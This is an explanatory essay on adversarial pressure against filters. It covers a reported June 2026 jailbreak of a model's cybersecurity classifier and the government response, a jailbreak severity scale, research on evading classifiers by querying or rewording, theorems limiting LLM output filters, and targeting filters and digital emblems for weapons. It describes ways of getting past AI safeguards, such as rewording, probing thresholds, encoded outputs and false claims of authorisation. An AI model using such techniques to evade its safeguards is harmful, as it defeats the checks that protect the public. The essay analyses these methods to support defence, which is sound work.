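A more important difference is that HaloGuard checks only the request. If a reworded request gets past it, nothing in this release checks the answer, so its owner needs other safeguards. Attackers can also download the model, which gives them full access to it.

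### The safety margin of Claude Fable 5

Requests about hacking are harder to filter than requests about nerve gas, because defenders and attackers ask for many of the same things. Anthropic faced this problem when it released Claude Fable 5 to the public on 9 June 2026. Fable 5 is the same underlying model as Claude Mythos 5, which Anthropic considered so good at finding and exploiting software flaws that it gave access only to selected organisations. The main difference between the two is the filter. Anthropic divides cybersecurity requests into four groups.

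| Category | Example | What the filter should do |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Prohibited use | Ransomware | Block |
| High-risk dual use | Testing a company's defences by breaking in | Block, until Anthropic can better control who is asking |
| Low-risk dual use | Finding flaws that other available tools can find | Allow many, but block a large fraction |
| Benign use | Debugging, installing security updates | Allow |

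The safety margin is the band of probably harmless requests that the filter blocks in order to catch more harmful ones. It covers much of the low-risk group and some of the benign group. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), a request must look very clearly safe to get through, and the company made this margin much larger for Fable 5 than for any earlier model.

The margin also gives some protection against rewording. If the filter starts blocking well before requests become dangerous, an attacker who makes a request look slightly more innocent may get past it, but will only unlock something in the margin. To unlock ransomware, the attacker has to shift the filter's result much further. Anthropic calls a bypass "minor" if it stays within the margin, "narrow" if it unlocks a particular harmful task, and "universal" if it unlocks a whole class of them.

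### The bypass of June 2026

Within days of the release, researchers at Amazon, one of Anthropic's largest investors, found prompts that got Fable 5 to identify several software vulnerabilities and, in one case, to write code demonstrating how to exploit the flaw. Amazon told Anthropic. *The week that changed AI* (Herrera and Nolan, 2026) reports that Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, then mentioned the finding to White House officials on 11 June, during a call meant to be about something else. They asked him to tell the treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, which he did the same day.

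Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026) reports that at least five other companies called senior officials. Fortune (2026) could not establish whether the White House had requested Amazon's tests of the model, though an unnamed source told Politico that the government had asked Amazon for feedback.

On 12 June the government imposed export controls. Anthropic now needed permission to give any foreign national access to Fable 5 or Mythos 5, including people inside the United States and its own employees. The company had no reliable way to check its users' nationality, so by about ten that evening it had suspended both models for everyone.

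The two sides disagree about how much warning there was. An official told Axios that the administration had spent hours that morning trying to persuade Anthropic to withdraw the model. A source at Anthropic described a 1 p.m. call that gave the company 90 minutes and no details of the threat.

Technical staff from Anthropic went to Washington that weekend, but the talks stalled. On 26 June the government allowed some American organisations to use Mythos 5 again. It lifted the controls on both models on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned to the public on 1 July. *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions* (Miller, 2026) reports that the decision to lift the controls followed a Commerce Department review of the security concerns.

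By then Anthropic had trained a new classifier, which it says blocks the technique in Amazon's report in over 99% of cases. The classifier also flags harmless requests more often during routine coding and debugging. When it blocks a request, the system tells the user and passes the request to a weaker model, Claude Opus 4.8, so a user whose request is wrongly blocked still gets an answer, though of lower quality. The 99% figure applies only to the technique Amazon described, and a filter that recognises one technique may still miss a variation on it.

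### Did the bypass matter?

Anthropic says Amazon's bypass reached only the safety margin and exposed no capability unique to Anthropic's strongest models. When Anthropic gave the same tasks to other models, Claude Opus 4.8, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7 all found the same vulnerabilities. Every model it tried could write the same demonstration, including the much smaller Claude Haiku 4.5.

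Katie Moussouris, who runs the firm Luta Security and received Amazon's report from Anthropic, broadly agreed. She told Axios that the researchers had asked the kind of questions that defenders normally ask, and that the government's response seemed out of proportion to the report.

The administration objected to the company's attitude as well as to the flaw. David Sacks, a Trump adviser, claimed that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, refused to fix the problem or pull the model, according to Tom's Hardware's *US government warned Anthropic that Fable 5 had been jailbroken*. A senior official blamed the company's "recklessness" for the export controls (Lawrence, 2026, *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models*). Another told Politico that the controls were "a last resort", as quoted by IAPP, an association of privacy professionals.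 An official also told Axios that the administration did not see other companies' models as national security threats, because none reached the level of Mythos.

That last remark points to the government's best argument. Anthropic's comparison shows that weaker models could do what Fable 5 did in Amazon's report, but not how much more Fable 5 would have done had someone used the same technique on harder targets. An official who knows that only a filter separates the public from Mythos has reason to worry about any hole in it. Still, the government has published no evidence that the technique achieved more than Amazon reported, and officials had other grounds for distrust. Herrera and Nolan cite a Washington Post report that the National Security Agency was pushing for emergency controls even before Fable's release, at a time when Anthropic had upset officials by widening access to Mythos.

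Amazon has said little in public. Its spokesperson said that governments often consult the company about possible security risks and that it does not disclose those conversations. According to Herrera and Nolan's sources, Jassy told Bessent that he was worried about the hacking abilities of all the leading models, including those of Anthropic's competitors.

Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) acknowledges that many users already found the safeguards too broad. The new classifier made this problem worse for programmers.

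### A scale for jailbreaks

The government and the company had no agreed way to rate how serious a bypass was. Anthropic has since drafted a scale, called Cyber Jailbreak Severity (CJS), with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners. It uses four axes to rate a jailbreak from CJS-0 (informational) to CJS-4 (critical), and each level is several times more serious than the one below.

| Axis | Question | Scores low if | Scores high if |
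| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Capability gain | How far does it take attackers beyond the tools they already have? | Weaker models or public tools can do the same | It greatly speeds up the work of experts |
| Breadth | How many kinds of attack does it help with? | It works on a single vulnerability | It works on many targets and tasks |
| Ease of weaponization | How much work does it take to turn the technique into an attack? | It needs skilled prompting and many retries | It works on the first or second try |
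| Discoverability | How easily could an attacker get hold of the technique? | It took specialists months and remains secret | It is already public |

The total score determines a provisional level, which reviewers may raise but not lower. A jailbreak that scores zero on capability gain is CJS-0 regardless of its other scores.

The baseline for capability gain changes over time. Anthropic gives the example of Log4Shell, a flaw in widely used software that became public in December 2021. A jailbreak that got a model to find this flaw before then would have been serious. The same jailbreak would score zero on capability gain today because every scanner detects the flaw.

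By Anthropic's account, the Amazon bypass added no capability, so the proposed scale would rate it CJS-0. Officials who believed that it unlocked dangerous abilities would rate it higher, and the two sides would need tests they both accept to settle the disagreement. The scale's baseline also moves, so if one company releases a capable model with poor safeguards, bypasses of everyone else's filters get lower severity ratings. That is a reasonable way to measure the extra harm from one bypass, but it gives no company a reason to be the first to improve.

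### Narrowing the margin, then holding back releases

The safety margin for biology was even wider. Anthropic launched Fable 5 with almost all biology questions blocked, including everyday ones about symptoms and laboratory results. *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (August 2026) describes how Anthropic rewrote the classifier's constitution to set out harmless uses in more detail, then generated new training data and retrained the classifier. In the company's tests, the system diverted about 85% fewer biology requests to a weaker model. Anthropic says the new classifier still generally catches harmful requests, but gives no figure for how many it misses. Professional research in fields such as virology and toxicology remained blocked.

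Anthropic defended the broad launch filter by arguing that waiting for a more precise one would have delayed Fable 5 by weeks or months. By the end of November 2026, however, it had paused the general release of new frontier models until its misuse filters improved, as Amodei announced in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*.

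## What an opponent gains from knowing the rules

Anthropic publishes a long list of the hacking requests that its filter should block, and anyone can read the Geneva Conventions. An opponent can learn from these texts what a filter checks for. But the filter also depends on a classifier and a threshold, and its owner can try to keep both secret.

### Rules, classifier and threshold

An opponent who knows the rules can tell which classification is worth faking. For example, someone who knows that a weapon must spare medical vehicles knows that a convincing fake ambulance would be useful, but they don't learn from the rule what the weapon's software would classify as an ambulance.

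To deceive the classifier, an opponent needs a copy of it, the chance to query it, or a substitute similar enough that an attack developed on the substitute also works on the original.

The threshold determines how far the opponent has to move the score. In the earlier example of the villager, the opponent had to raise a log-odds score from −2.94 to 2.20, a distance of 5.14. An opponent who knows only that the threshold lies between 0.90 and 0.99 must aim for 0.99 to be safe. That is 4.60 in log-odds, so the distance grows by almost half, to 7.54. But an opponent who can adjust the score finely and see each verdict can find the threshold quickly, because each query can halve the uncertainty. Seven queries would narrow a range of eight log-odds units to less than a tenth of a unit.

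In war the rules are the hardest of the three to hide. States publish treaties so that soldiers and civilians on all sides know what protects them and medics know which emblem to wear. An army can keep its rules of engagement secret, but an enemy can safely assume that a lawful weapon's software contains the main prohibitions of the Geneva Conventions.

### A game between spammer and filter

Research on how much it helps to know a filter's rules began with junk email. *Adversarial Classification* (Dalvi, Domingos and colleagues, 2004) treated spam filtering as a game in which each side knows everything about the other. The filter adds up word weights, and the spammer incurs a penalty for each change to a message. The spammer looks for the set of changes with the lowest total penalty that gets the message through, and makes them only if that penalty is less than the value of getting through.

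The researchers tried this on 2,412 legitimate messages and 481 spam messages from a linguistics mailing list. An ordinary filter missed 94 of the spam messages. They then let the spammer add up to 20 innocent-sounding words to each message, and the filter missed all 481. When the spammer could only replace words with synonyms, the filter missed 408.

A filter can use the same reasoning in reverse. For each incoming message, the improved filter considered which spam messages a rational spammer would have turned into this one, and added their probabilities to the probability that the message was spam. When the spam contained added words, the filter missed 93 spam messages, about as many as before anyone tampered with the mail. It blocked no legitimate messages, while the ordinary filter blocked two. When the spam used synonyms, the improved filter still missed 164.

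That recovery is remarkable, but the filter was designed with exact information about the spammer's costs and on the correct assumption that the spammer was responding to the older filter. Dalvi and colleagues also let both sides keep adapting, and when spammers disguised their messages by adding words, the contest never settled. The added words appeared in so much spam that the filter stopped treating them as innocent. Spammers then dropped them, the words came to look innocent again, and the cycle repeated.

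### Learning a secret filter by querying it

Few opponents know a filter this well. *Adversarial Learning* (Lowd and Meek, 2005) called it unrealistic to assume perfect knowledge and asked what an opponent could achieve by sending messages and seeing which ones the filter blocked. The opponent needs to find only one easy disguise that works, which doesn't require reconstructing the whole filter.

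Their theorems concern linear filters, which compare a weighted sum with a threshold. If the opponent can adjust each feature of the input smoothly, they can get as close as they like to the smallest change that gets past the filter, and the number of queries grows only polynomially with the size of the problem. Features that are either present or absent, like words in an email, are harder. Even finding out whether a given feature can ever affect the verdict is NP-complete, which means no efficient general method is known. But even if much about the filter remains unknown, the opponent can efficiently find a disguise that needs at most twice the minimum number of changes, provided that every change counts equally.

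Lowd and Meek tested this on two spam filters trained on 500,000 Hotmail messages. Both were strict enough to block 10% of legitimate mail. The table gives the median results for an opponent who had only a list of common English words or a dictionary.

| Filter | Words the opponent could use | Queries | Words changed in the final message |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Naive Bayes | 1,000 most common | 25,000 | 34 |
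| Naive Bayes | 23,000 from a dictionary | 261,000 | 23 |
| Maximum entropy | 1,000 most common | 10,000 | 12 |
| Maximum entropy | 23,000 from a dictionary | 119,000 | 10 |

The typical disguise needed 11% to 17% more changes than the minimum, and none needed more than 50% extra. These figures leave out the runs in which the search never got started, which were 16% of runs for the naive Bayes filter and 28% for the other. Lowd and Meek thought that an opponent could usually avoid this problem by starting from a different pair of messages. They designed their method to be easy to analyse, and expected that someone who knew the field could manage with far fewer queries.

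Secrecy gives more protection when queries are slow or easy to detect. An opponent who can send a filter ten messages a second can make 10,000 queries in about 17 minutes. Showing an armed drone one test object a day, the same number would take 27 years, and the drone's owners would probably detect the attempts. Modern classifiers are not linear, so the theorems do not carry over to them. Lowd and Meek also left open whether knowledge gained from a filter is still useful after its owner retrains it.

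### When everyone can see the threshold

An owner who expects the filter to become known can design it accordingly. In *Strategic Classification*, Hardt, Megiddo and colleagues (2015) studied a game in which the owner publishes a classifier and the people it judges then decide whether to change their inputs. The owner wants to classify people as they were before any change. Acceptance scores 1 and rejection −1, so a person who would be rejected changes their inputs if doing so gets them accepted and subtracts less than 2 from their score.

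In a simple example, a filter approves requests with a harmlessness score of at least 2.0. Each requester gains 1 from approval and nothing from rejection, and loses 2 for each unit they add to their score. Anyone less than 0.5 below the threshold will raise their score to reach it, because they lose less than 1 by doing so. The filter's owner can respond by raising the threshold to 2.5.

| Person | Score before any change | Threshold of 2.0 | Threshold of 2.5 |
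| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Opponent far from the line | 1.4 | Blocked, since moving would cost 1.2 | Blocked |
| Opponent near the line | 1.6 | Pays 0.8 and passes | Blocked, since moving would cost 1.8 |
| Honest person who rewords | 2.3 | Passes | Pays 0.4 and passes |
| Honest person who does not reword | 2.3 | Passes | Blocked |
| Honest person well above the line | 2.7 | Passes | Passes |

If all the honest people respond as the model predicts, the higher threshold works perfectly. Everyone who started above 2.0 can reach 2.5 at a cost of less than 1, and nobody who started below 2.0 finds the change worth its cost. The owner's accuracy then looks excellent, but Hardt and colleagues do not count the cost to honest people against the owner.

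Raising the threshold also blocks honest people, many of whom do not reword what they write to pass it. They may not know where the threshold is, or that there is one. Suppose that a hundred honest people have scores spread evenly between 2.0 and 4.0 and do not reword anything. Raising the threshold by 0.5 blocks 25 of them. If changing a score takes half the effort, the owner has to raise the threshold by 1.0 to keep opponents out, which blocks 50. The safety margin in Claude Fable 5's filter makes a similar trade, keeping out more opponents but also blocking some honest programmers and security staff.

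Hardt and colleagues also tried their approach on review spam from Apontador, a Brazilian social network. It was more accurate than a standard classifier even when people gamed the system only a little, and even when the researchers' estimates of how hard gaming was were somewhat wrong.

### Features that are cheap to fake

If opponents can freely change the features a classifier measures, no threshold helps. The choice of features therefore matters more than where the threshold is set. Hardt and colleagues give the example of a school that discovers that children from homes with many books do well. The number of books predicts success until parents learn that the school counts them. Some will then fill the attic with books that nobody reads.

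Their main theorem makes this precise for costs with a simple structure, in which each state has a number and moving to a higher-numbered state costs the difference. With such costs, the classifier's owner loses nothing by ignoring every feature that people can change for free and setting a single threshold on the number of the state they end up in. Without this structure, finding even a nearly optimal classifier is NP-hard. *On the Computational Complexity of Performative Prediction* (2026) adds that, in general, even a local optimum can't be found efficiently unless two classes of problem that most theorists think are different are the same.

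A filter that approved anyone who paid a large fee would be expensive to deceive, but the fee would not show whether a request was harmful. The best features are hard to fake because they are part of what the rule is about. A spammer can easily add friendly words to a message, but removing the link to the malicious software defeats the purpose of sending it. A fighter can paint a red cross on a truck in minutes, but if the rule protects people who carry no weapons and he leaves his rifle behind to satisfy it, he is unarmed until he finds another weapon.

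Rewording a request to a chatbot is usually easy. An opponent can change the tone, change the vocabulary or add a polite explanation in a few seconds each. It is harder for them to give up the content that makes an answer useful.

### Facts that are not in the input

Some predicates depend on facts that the input does not contain. Under "high-risk dual use", Anthropic's published list of categories includes breaking into systems, extending one's access once inside, and writing code that exploits a flaw. Security professionals do all of these during authorised tests, and criminals do them during attacks. Anthropic says the difference is context: "who is doing the work, and under what authorization?"

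A classifier that reads only the request cannot tell honest senders from criminals who send the same text. Suppose a thousand people send identical requests and 50 of them are criminals. The classifier gives every copy the same score, so the filter either blocks all of them, including 950 from honest people, or approves all of them, including 50 from criminals. Blocking some copies at random would only mix the two errors. More training cannot help, because the text doesn't contain the difference between the two groups. The criminals need no knowledge of the classifier and only have to ask as a professional would.

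Asking people to state their authority does not solve the problem because, in the terms of the worked example, a false statement takes no effort. The operators of the 2025 hacking campaign told Claude that they worked for security firms. The access controls that Anthropic wants before it unblocks this category would add a fact from outside the text, a verified identity, which is harder to forge than a typed claim.

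A weapon's sensors may be unable to distinguish lawful targets from unlawful ones. A camera can show that a man is walking towards a checkpoint with his hands half raised, but not whether he means to surrender. Two trucks may look identical from above even though one is carrying fuel to a hospital and the other to a tank unit. An enemy who knows the rules can avoid the need for disguise by operating in situations where lawful and unlawful targets look alike.

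### What two theoretical papers prove

Two papers prove that, under certain assumptions, no classifier, however good, can correctly judge everything in the text.

*LLM Censorship* (Glukhov, Shumailov and colleagues, 2023) begins with computer programs. If a rule forbids programs that behave in a certain way, no algorithm can decide correctly for every program whether it is forbidden. This follows from Rice's theorem, a result from the 1950s. The theorem assumes programs and computers of unlimited size, and Glukhov and colleagues acknowledge that it does not strictly apply to real machines.

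Glukhov and colleagues' other main result does apply to answers of limited length. They assume that the model can express its answer in any reversible code the user specifies, that the user may know how to decode it, and that the filter should treat an encoded forbidden answer as forbidden. A filter that judges only the output, without knowing which codes the user knows, can then be consistent only by allowing everything or nothing, because any harmless text might be an encoded forbidden one. They point out that models at the time often made mistakes in following such instructions, although tools could make up for this.

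Ball, Gluch and colleagues (2025), in *On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment*, studied filters that run separately from the model they guard. Their main theorem shows that, for some models, filters that read the request and use much less computation than the model cannot distinguish certain harmful requests from innocent ones. The proof assumes the existence of time-lock puzzles, which are quick to create but cannot be solved without a certain amount of computing time. A related theorem covers filters that read the answer, even ones that use more computation than the model, when judging the harm is itself too difficult for the filter.

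Ball and colleagues' proofs cover only some models. They built these models to make filtering fail, and they concede that the models behave in a contrived way. They defend the exercise by pointing to cryptography, where weaknesses that once looked artificial have led to real thefts, including one of more than $60 million from a system on the Ethereum blockchain in 2016. That is a fair reason to distrust a claim that a filter is secure in principle, but it is not evidence that any particular filter in use has the weakness.

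In *Extending the Formalism and Theoretical Foundations of Cryptography to AI*, Villa, Kohno and colleagues (2026) object that the theorem about answers lets an adversary choose both the model and the standard that defines harm, and gives the filter no access to that standard. They argue that a model built this way would already have failed a more basic requirement, to behave as intended when nobody is attacking it. Their objection does not refute the proof, but it makes the result less relevant to an owner who has trained the model and written the rules.

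### What the theorems leave possible

In *No Perfect Guardrail & No Perfect Guard*, Amer, Kinczel and Long (2026) consider a model that can produce any finite text. They show that a filter can block every forbidden output and pass every permitted one if and only if some algorithm can decide whether an output breaks the rule. An algorithm can check an output against a list of banned phrases. But no algorithm can decide for every program whether it would do something harmful when run, so every filter for a ban on such programs makes infinitely many mistakes.

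If the model's answers have a maximum length, a perfect filter for any fixed set of forbidden texts exists in principle, even if nobody knows how to build it. This does not contradict Glukhov and colleagues, because in their work, which texts are forbidden depends on what the reader can decode.

The most useful exception for action filters is to check actions as a program runs instead of judging its text in advance. No algorithm can always tell from a program's text whether it will delete a protected file. But software that can see and stop every action can block all such deletions without interfering with anything else, as long as the owner can list the harmful actions. This works for deletions and bank transfers, but not when the harm lies in a text that the program gives to somebody, because the filter still has to judge that text.

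Nor do the theorems imply that filters err often in ordinary use. Amer and colleagues show that for any given pattern of use there is a filter that passes nothing forbidden and wrongly blocks as small a share as one likes. The catch is that an adversary does not follow the pattern. If a share a of uses comes from adversaries, a share s of their attempts succeed, and each success does at least L in damage, the expected loss per use is at least

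a × s × L

In a hypothetical system, one use in 10,000 comes from an adversary who succeeds one time in ten and does $1 million of damage with each success. Wrongful approvals would then occur in only one use in 100,000, but the damage would average $10 per use of the system.

Neither paper rules out methods that look inside the model. Glukhov and colleagues say they did not consider them, and the theorems of Ball and colleagues concern filters without access to the model's internals. *Safety Beyond the Interface* (2026) argues that separate guard models miss a rich source of evidence because they have no access to the internals of the model they protect. Anthropic's probe does have this access, since it reads the guarded model's activations. That makes it reasonable to try, but no theorem guarantees that it will work.

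Glukhov and colleagues recommend treating the problem as one of computer security. The owner would assume that some harmful text will get through and limit what untrusted users and inputs can reach. For example, an agent that reads a stranger's email can be denied permission to move money.

### Secrecy or publication

In *AI in Weapons*, Scholz and Galliott propose a simple filter that can only abort an attack, for example when the weapon's camera unexpectedly detects a red cross or a sign of surrender. They want states to share the algorithms and training images, partly so that poorer countries can afford such filters, and partly because exposing the filters to countermeasures would lead to versions that are harder to fool. Open image collections would let researchers everywhere test ways of fooling the filters under realistic conditions.

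Scholz and Galliott also have an answer to false red crosses. An army could use surveillance to notice each new emblem and then check it with the Red Cross. Their weapon would react only to protected objects that the attack's planners did not expect, so a cross the planners had already judged false would not stop it. However, a cross painted an hour before the attack would still be unexpected. They were also reassured by a finding that altered stop signs did not fool standard detectors, but other researchers overturned that finding within months.

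The argument against publication is that attackers benefit immediately, while defenders benefit only after they have found the weakness, retrained the classifier and installed the new version in every weapon. Someone who discovers a pattern that makes soldiers look like medics to the classifier may also prefer to keep it secret until a war. Publishing only the training images reveals less than publishing the model, but it still helps an opponent build a substitute model.

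Hardt and colleagues take a position between the two. They write that secrecy is "not a robust solution", because information leaks and outsiders can learn from a classifier's decisions, but accept that some classifiers may perform well only if they remain secret. Secrecy can also hurt accuracy. *Strategic Classification in the Dark* (Ghalme, Nair and colleagues, 2021) calls the resulting increase in error the "price of opacity", and gives a condition that guarantees it is positive, which makes publishing the better policy. In the worked example, this could happen when the honest person with a score of 2.3, who would have paid 0.4 to pass the threshold of 2.5, wrongly believes that the threshold is 2.0. They leave their score unchanged, and the filter blocks a harmless request.

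This argument is strongest where most people are honest and can respond, as with loan applicants. It is weak for a villager under a drone, who cannot be expected to study a classifier and dress accordingly. The villager needs the rules to be public, so that others can hold the drone's owners to them, and needs the enemy not to have a copy of the model.

Anthropic roughly follows that division with Fable 5. It publishes its categories but keeps the classifiers private, and it invites outside researchers to report ways around them through HackerOne, a platform for reporting security flaws. This gives the company some of the testing that Scholz and Galliott hope for without giving everyone the model. An army could invite testers too, but the enemy may recover its classifier from a captured drone, so an army that relies on secrecy also needs a replacement classifier ready for when the first is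 exposed.

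## Thresholds, cross-checks and human review

An owner who expects opponents to fool the classifier can still choose how far the filter relies on it. The easiest thing to change is the certainty threshold. The villager in the earlier example has a combatant score of 0.05. Suppose an enemy soldier in plain view scores 0.995. The table shows how far, in log-odds, an opponent has to move each score to cause an error.

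| Threshold | Rise needed for a wrongful approval (villager) | Fall needed for a wrongful block (soldier) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0.90 | 5.14 | 3.10 |
| 0.95 | 5.89 | 2.35 |
| 0.99 | 7.54 | 0.70 |

Each row adds up to 8.24, the distance between the two scores. A stricter threshold makes the wrongful approval harder to cause and the wrongful block easier by the same amount. To make both harder, the owner needs a classifier that separates villagers from soldiers more widely, or evidence from another source.

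The owner also has to choose what the filter does when the evidence is insufficient. A patrolling drone that holds fire usually misses one opportunity, but a ship may be lost if the gun protecting it from missiles holds fire. Amoroso, Garcia and Tamburrini (2022) note in *The Weapon that Mistook a School Bus for an Ostrich* that purely defensive systems like this, such as the American Phalanx, attract little objection because they react faster than people can. Holding fire by default would help an attacker, who wants the filter to block the gun wrongly. A wide safety margin is more acceptable for a chatbot, since a user who gets a refusal can usually look elsewhere.

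### A weapon that can only abort

Scholz and Galliott take the cautious default to its limit with their abort-only filter, which leaves the choice of target to people. They contrast it with Arkin's governor, which can make fatal mistakes in more ways because it also has to reason about obligations and proportionality.

Deceiving the filter cannot start an attack that no person ordered. If an opponent hides a hospital's red cross from the camera, the strike goes ahead, as it would have without the filter. The filter can therefore increase the risk to civilians only indirectly, for instance if planners check targets less carefully because they expect the weapon to catch their mistakes.

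A fighter can try to make the filter wrongly block a strike by displaying a false red cross. Scholz and Galliott reply that the weapon would ignore any cross the planners have already judged false, but this helps only after the first aborted strike. If the target is a building, the trick would delay the attack and perhaps waste one weapon. A truck would probably be gone before a second strike. Ignoring those crosses also puts real hospitals at risk, because the weapon would ignore a genuine emblem that planners had mistaken for a fake.

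Their other reply, checking suspicious emblems with the Red Cross, assumes that the Red Cross would know which ones are genuine. D'Cunha and Vignati, advisers at the International Committee of the Red Cross, explain that no central body controls or distributes the physical emblem. The competent authority on each side decides when and where its medical services display it. The Red Cross can vouch for its own sites, but it may not know about an army's field ambulance. The army that owns the ambulance would know, but it would have a reason to lie if the emblem were false.

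Scholz and Galliott also consider an enemy who blinds or damages the weapon's sensor. They argue that a humanitarian site would not do this, so the filter has nothing to protect. That is reasonable when the target itself does the jamming, but a jammer can affect a wide area, which may include a clinic that has done nothing to lose its protection.

### Two sensors and one disguise

Suppose a disguise fools a weapon's camera 30% of the time and its heat sensor 20% of the time, and the filter approves an attack only if both indicate a lawful target. If the failures are independent, the disguise fools both sensors 0.3 × 0.2 = 6% of the time. If the heat sensor fails only when the camera also fails, the figure is 20%. This is the maximum, because the two sensors can't fail together more often than the heat sensor fails.

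The same rule makes wrongful blocks easier, since one false report is enough. The table assumes the same probabilities for a disguise meant to make a lawful target look unlawful.

| What the opponent needs | Failures independent | Failures overlap completely |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Wrongful approval: fool both sensors | 6% | 20% |
| Wrongful block: fool at least one | 44% | 30% |

A filter can also decide by majority. Hinck, Schöttler and colleagues (2024), in *A next-generation protective emblem*, describe the SMArt 155, an artillery round that searches the ground within about 150 metres and attacks without human approval. It uses infrared and radar sensors to test a target's shape, material and temperature, and attacks if at least two of the three match. Suppose an opponent can falsify each test independently with probability 0.2. The chance of falsifying at least two is 10.4%, whether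 the opponent wants an approval or a block. If the round required all three tests to match, the chance of a wrongful approval would fall to 0.8%, but the chance of a wrongful block would rise to 48.8%.

Tests of shape, material and temperature can establish that something is an armoured vehicle, but armies also use armoured vehicles as ambulances. Hinck and colleagues print a photograph of two British vehicles of the same type, one used by engineers and the other by medics, that are hard to tell apart except by small attached emblems. Both vehicles would give the same results on all three tests, so correct readings could still lead to an attack on the medics.

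Soldiers who ride in a real ambulance exploit the same weakness in the other direction. The vehicle's appearance and heat are those of an ambulance, so adding a third sensor that measures its outside would not help. Other disguises fool two sensors at once for physical reasons. For example, a heavy insulating cover hides both a gun's outline and its heat.

The sensors may also share software. Hinck and colleagues suggest combining ordinary and thermal images in a single neural network that recognises wounded and surrendering people by their posture and body temperature. This could improve accuracy, but a mistake in the network would then affect how both images are interpreted. They warn that an enemy could work out which postures or movements the network had learned and train soldiers to imitate them. A soldier who crawls like a wounded person shows the same false posture to both cameras.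 Owners therefore have to measure how often one disguise defeats both sensors, which can't be worked out from each sensor's separate error rate.

### Forged positions and identities

A filter that looks up hospitals or permitted zones on a map depends on the weapon's position being correct. A satellite navigation receiver times signals from at least four satellites and calculates its distance from each. The signals are very faint when they reach the ground, so a nearby transmitter can drown them out with false ones. A timing error of a millionth of a second in one signal changes the calculated distance to that satellite by about 300 metres.

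Suppose a filter forbids attacks within 200 metres of a listed hospital, and a target is standing 50 metres from one. False signals shift the weapon's calculated position by 400 metres, and the target's calculated position moves with it. On the map, the target is now at least 350 metres from the hospital, so the filter approves the attack, even if the camera has identified everything in view correctly.

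A weapon is harder to deceive about its location if it has an independent source of position. Inertial navigation tracks the weapon's own movements. Terrain contour matching compares the height of the ground below with a stored map, and an opponent can't move the hills it relies on. However, inertial estimates drift with time, terrain matching works poorly over flat country, and a small false shift in position may fall within the disagreement that the system tolerates.

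The list of protected places also has to influence the people or software choosing the target. Hinck and colleagues cite several attacks on medical sites that happened even though protected zones had been set up using transmitted coordinates. One was the American air strike that destroyed a hospital in Kunduz, Afghanistan, in 2015 and killed 42 people.

Ships broadcast their identity and position through the Automatic Identification System, but the standard message contains no proof of who sent it. The convoy with false medical codes relied on the same kind of unproved claim. Radar can expose a ship that reports a false position, because the ship's echo comes from somewhere else, but not one that reports its true position under a false name.

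Military systems for identifying friends can use secret codes, which are much harder to forge, but these systems identify only friends. An ambulance or fishing boat that doesn't answer is no more likely to be hostile than any other vehicle without the code.

Hinck and colleagues also discuss fitting every portable weapon in the world with a radio tag, so that an autonomous weapon could treat anyone without a tag as protected. They acknowledge that every manufacturer would have to take part and that armies would have to modify all their existing weapons. Even then, a fighter could be treated as protected by removing the tag from his rifle.

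### Emblems with a signature

Cryptography can make some claims of protection hard to forge. A signer keeps one key secret and publishes a matching one. Anyone with the public key can check that the holder of the secret key signed a message and that nobody has altered it since, but they cannot use the public key to sign messages.

*ADEM Core Specification* (Linker, 2026) applies this to servers and other networked equipment through the Authentic Digital Emblem (ADEM). An emblem is a short statement that certain network addresses are protected, with a start and an end date. A hospital can sign its own emblem, but an enemy has no reason to trust the hospital's key. An authority such as a state therefore signs a second statement, called an endorsement, which links the key to the hospital and confirms that the hospital may issue emblems. The endorsement can limit which addresses the hospital's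 emblems may cover and for how long.

An army that finds the emblem checks the signatures, the dates and these limits, and then decides whether it trusts the authority. It may reject an endorsement from the enemy's health ministry and accept one from a neutral state. Organisations must also register their main keys in public logs, so they cannot later deny that a key was theirs.

For a hospital building, Hinck and colleagues propose a procedure that involves several signals:

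1. The hospital constantly transmits its position and a code by radar.
2. The approaching weapon works out where it is and asks a database whether a protected site is registered there and whether the code is genuine.
3. The weapon sends a radio signal to a tag at the hospital and waits for the reply.
4. If the reply arrives, the weapon abandons the attack.

Long-range signals could give up to 30 seconds' warning before a missile arrives. However, an ordinary digital certificate takes one to two kilobytes and may not fit on a passive radio tag, which holds about one. An authority could withdraw the certificate of anyone who misused it, but a weapon that had lost its connection would not receive notice of the withdrawal. An enemy could make a hospital look unprotected by jamming its transmissions, so a missing signal should never count as evidence that a site is a lawful target.

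Moving vehicles are harder to protect, because a database cannot list a fixed position for them. If an ambulance transmits a signed emblem, an enemy can record the signal and replay it from a tank. A weapon could detect the replay by sending a new question each time, but the question would reveal that the weapon was approaching. *Digital Emblems* (Fainchtein, Linker and colleagues, 2026) lists undetectable checking among the requirements for emblems under the law of war, because attackers will not look for an emblem if doing so alerts the target. The ambulance could avoid the need for a question by transmitting the time and its position with a new signature every few seconds, but this would reveal its location to everyone, including those who attack ambulances.

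### What a signature cannot prove

A valid emblem proves that an authorised organisation issued it for a particular asset, but not what the asset is doing. If an army loads mortar shells into an ambulance with a genuine emblem, every signature remains valid. The same problem arises with computers. *Oblivious Digital Tokens* (2025) considers a dishonest administrator who routes unprotected traffic through a protected device, and proposes emblems that the device generates afresh as proof of its status.

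Fainchtein and colleagues describe a close parallel in diplomatic pouches, which customs officers may not open and which smugglers have used for drugs. A signed record can show that an officer checked a pouch's emblem at a certain time and place, but showing that nobody tampered with the pouch would also take a documented chain of custody or physical seals. For an ambulance, somebody trusted by both sides would have to inspect the load and seal the doors, but medics need to open them.

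Authentication still prevents the simplest deceptions. A fighter could no longer fake a convincing emblem with red paint, and an army that misused a genuine one would leave a signed record of its responsibility. But Hinck and colleagues think a digital emblem could be more tempting to misuse than a painted one, because it would stop an autonomous weapon outright.

### The ICRC's project in 2026

The ICRC has been working on a digital emblem since 2020. According to its *Modern Warfare; Timeless Emblems*, the ICRC chose ADEM after nearly four years of consultations. It launched the project's second phase in Geneva on 9 July 2026 with partners including the Swiss government and Microsoft, according to the Order of Malta's *Global Launch of the Digital Emblem Project, Phase II* (2026).

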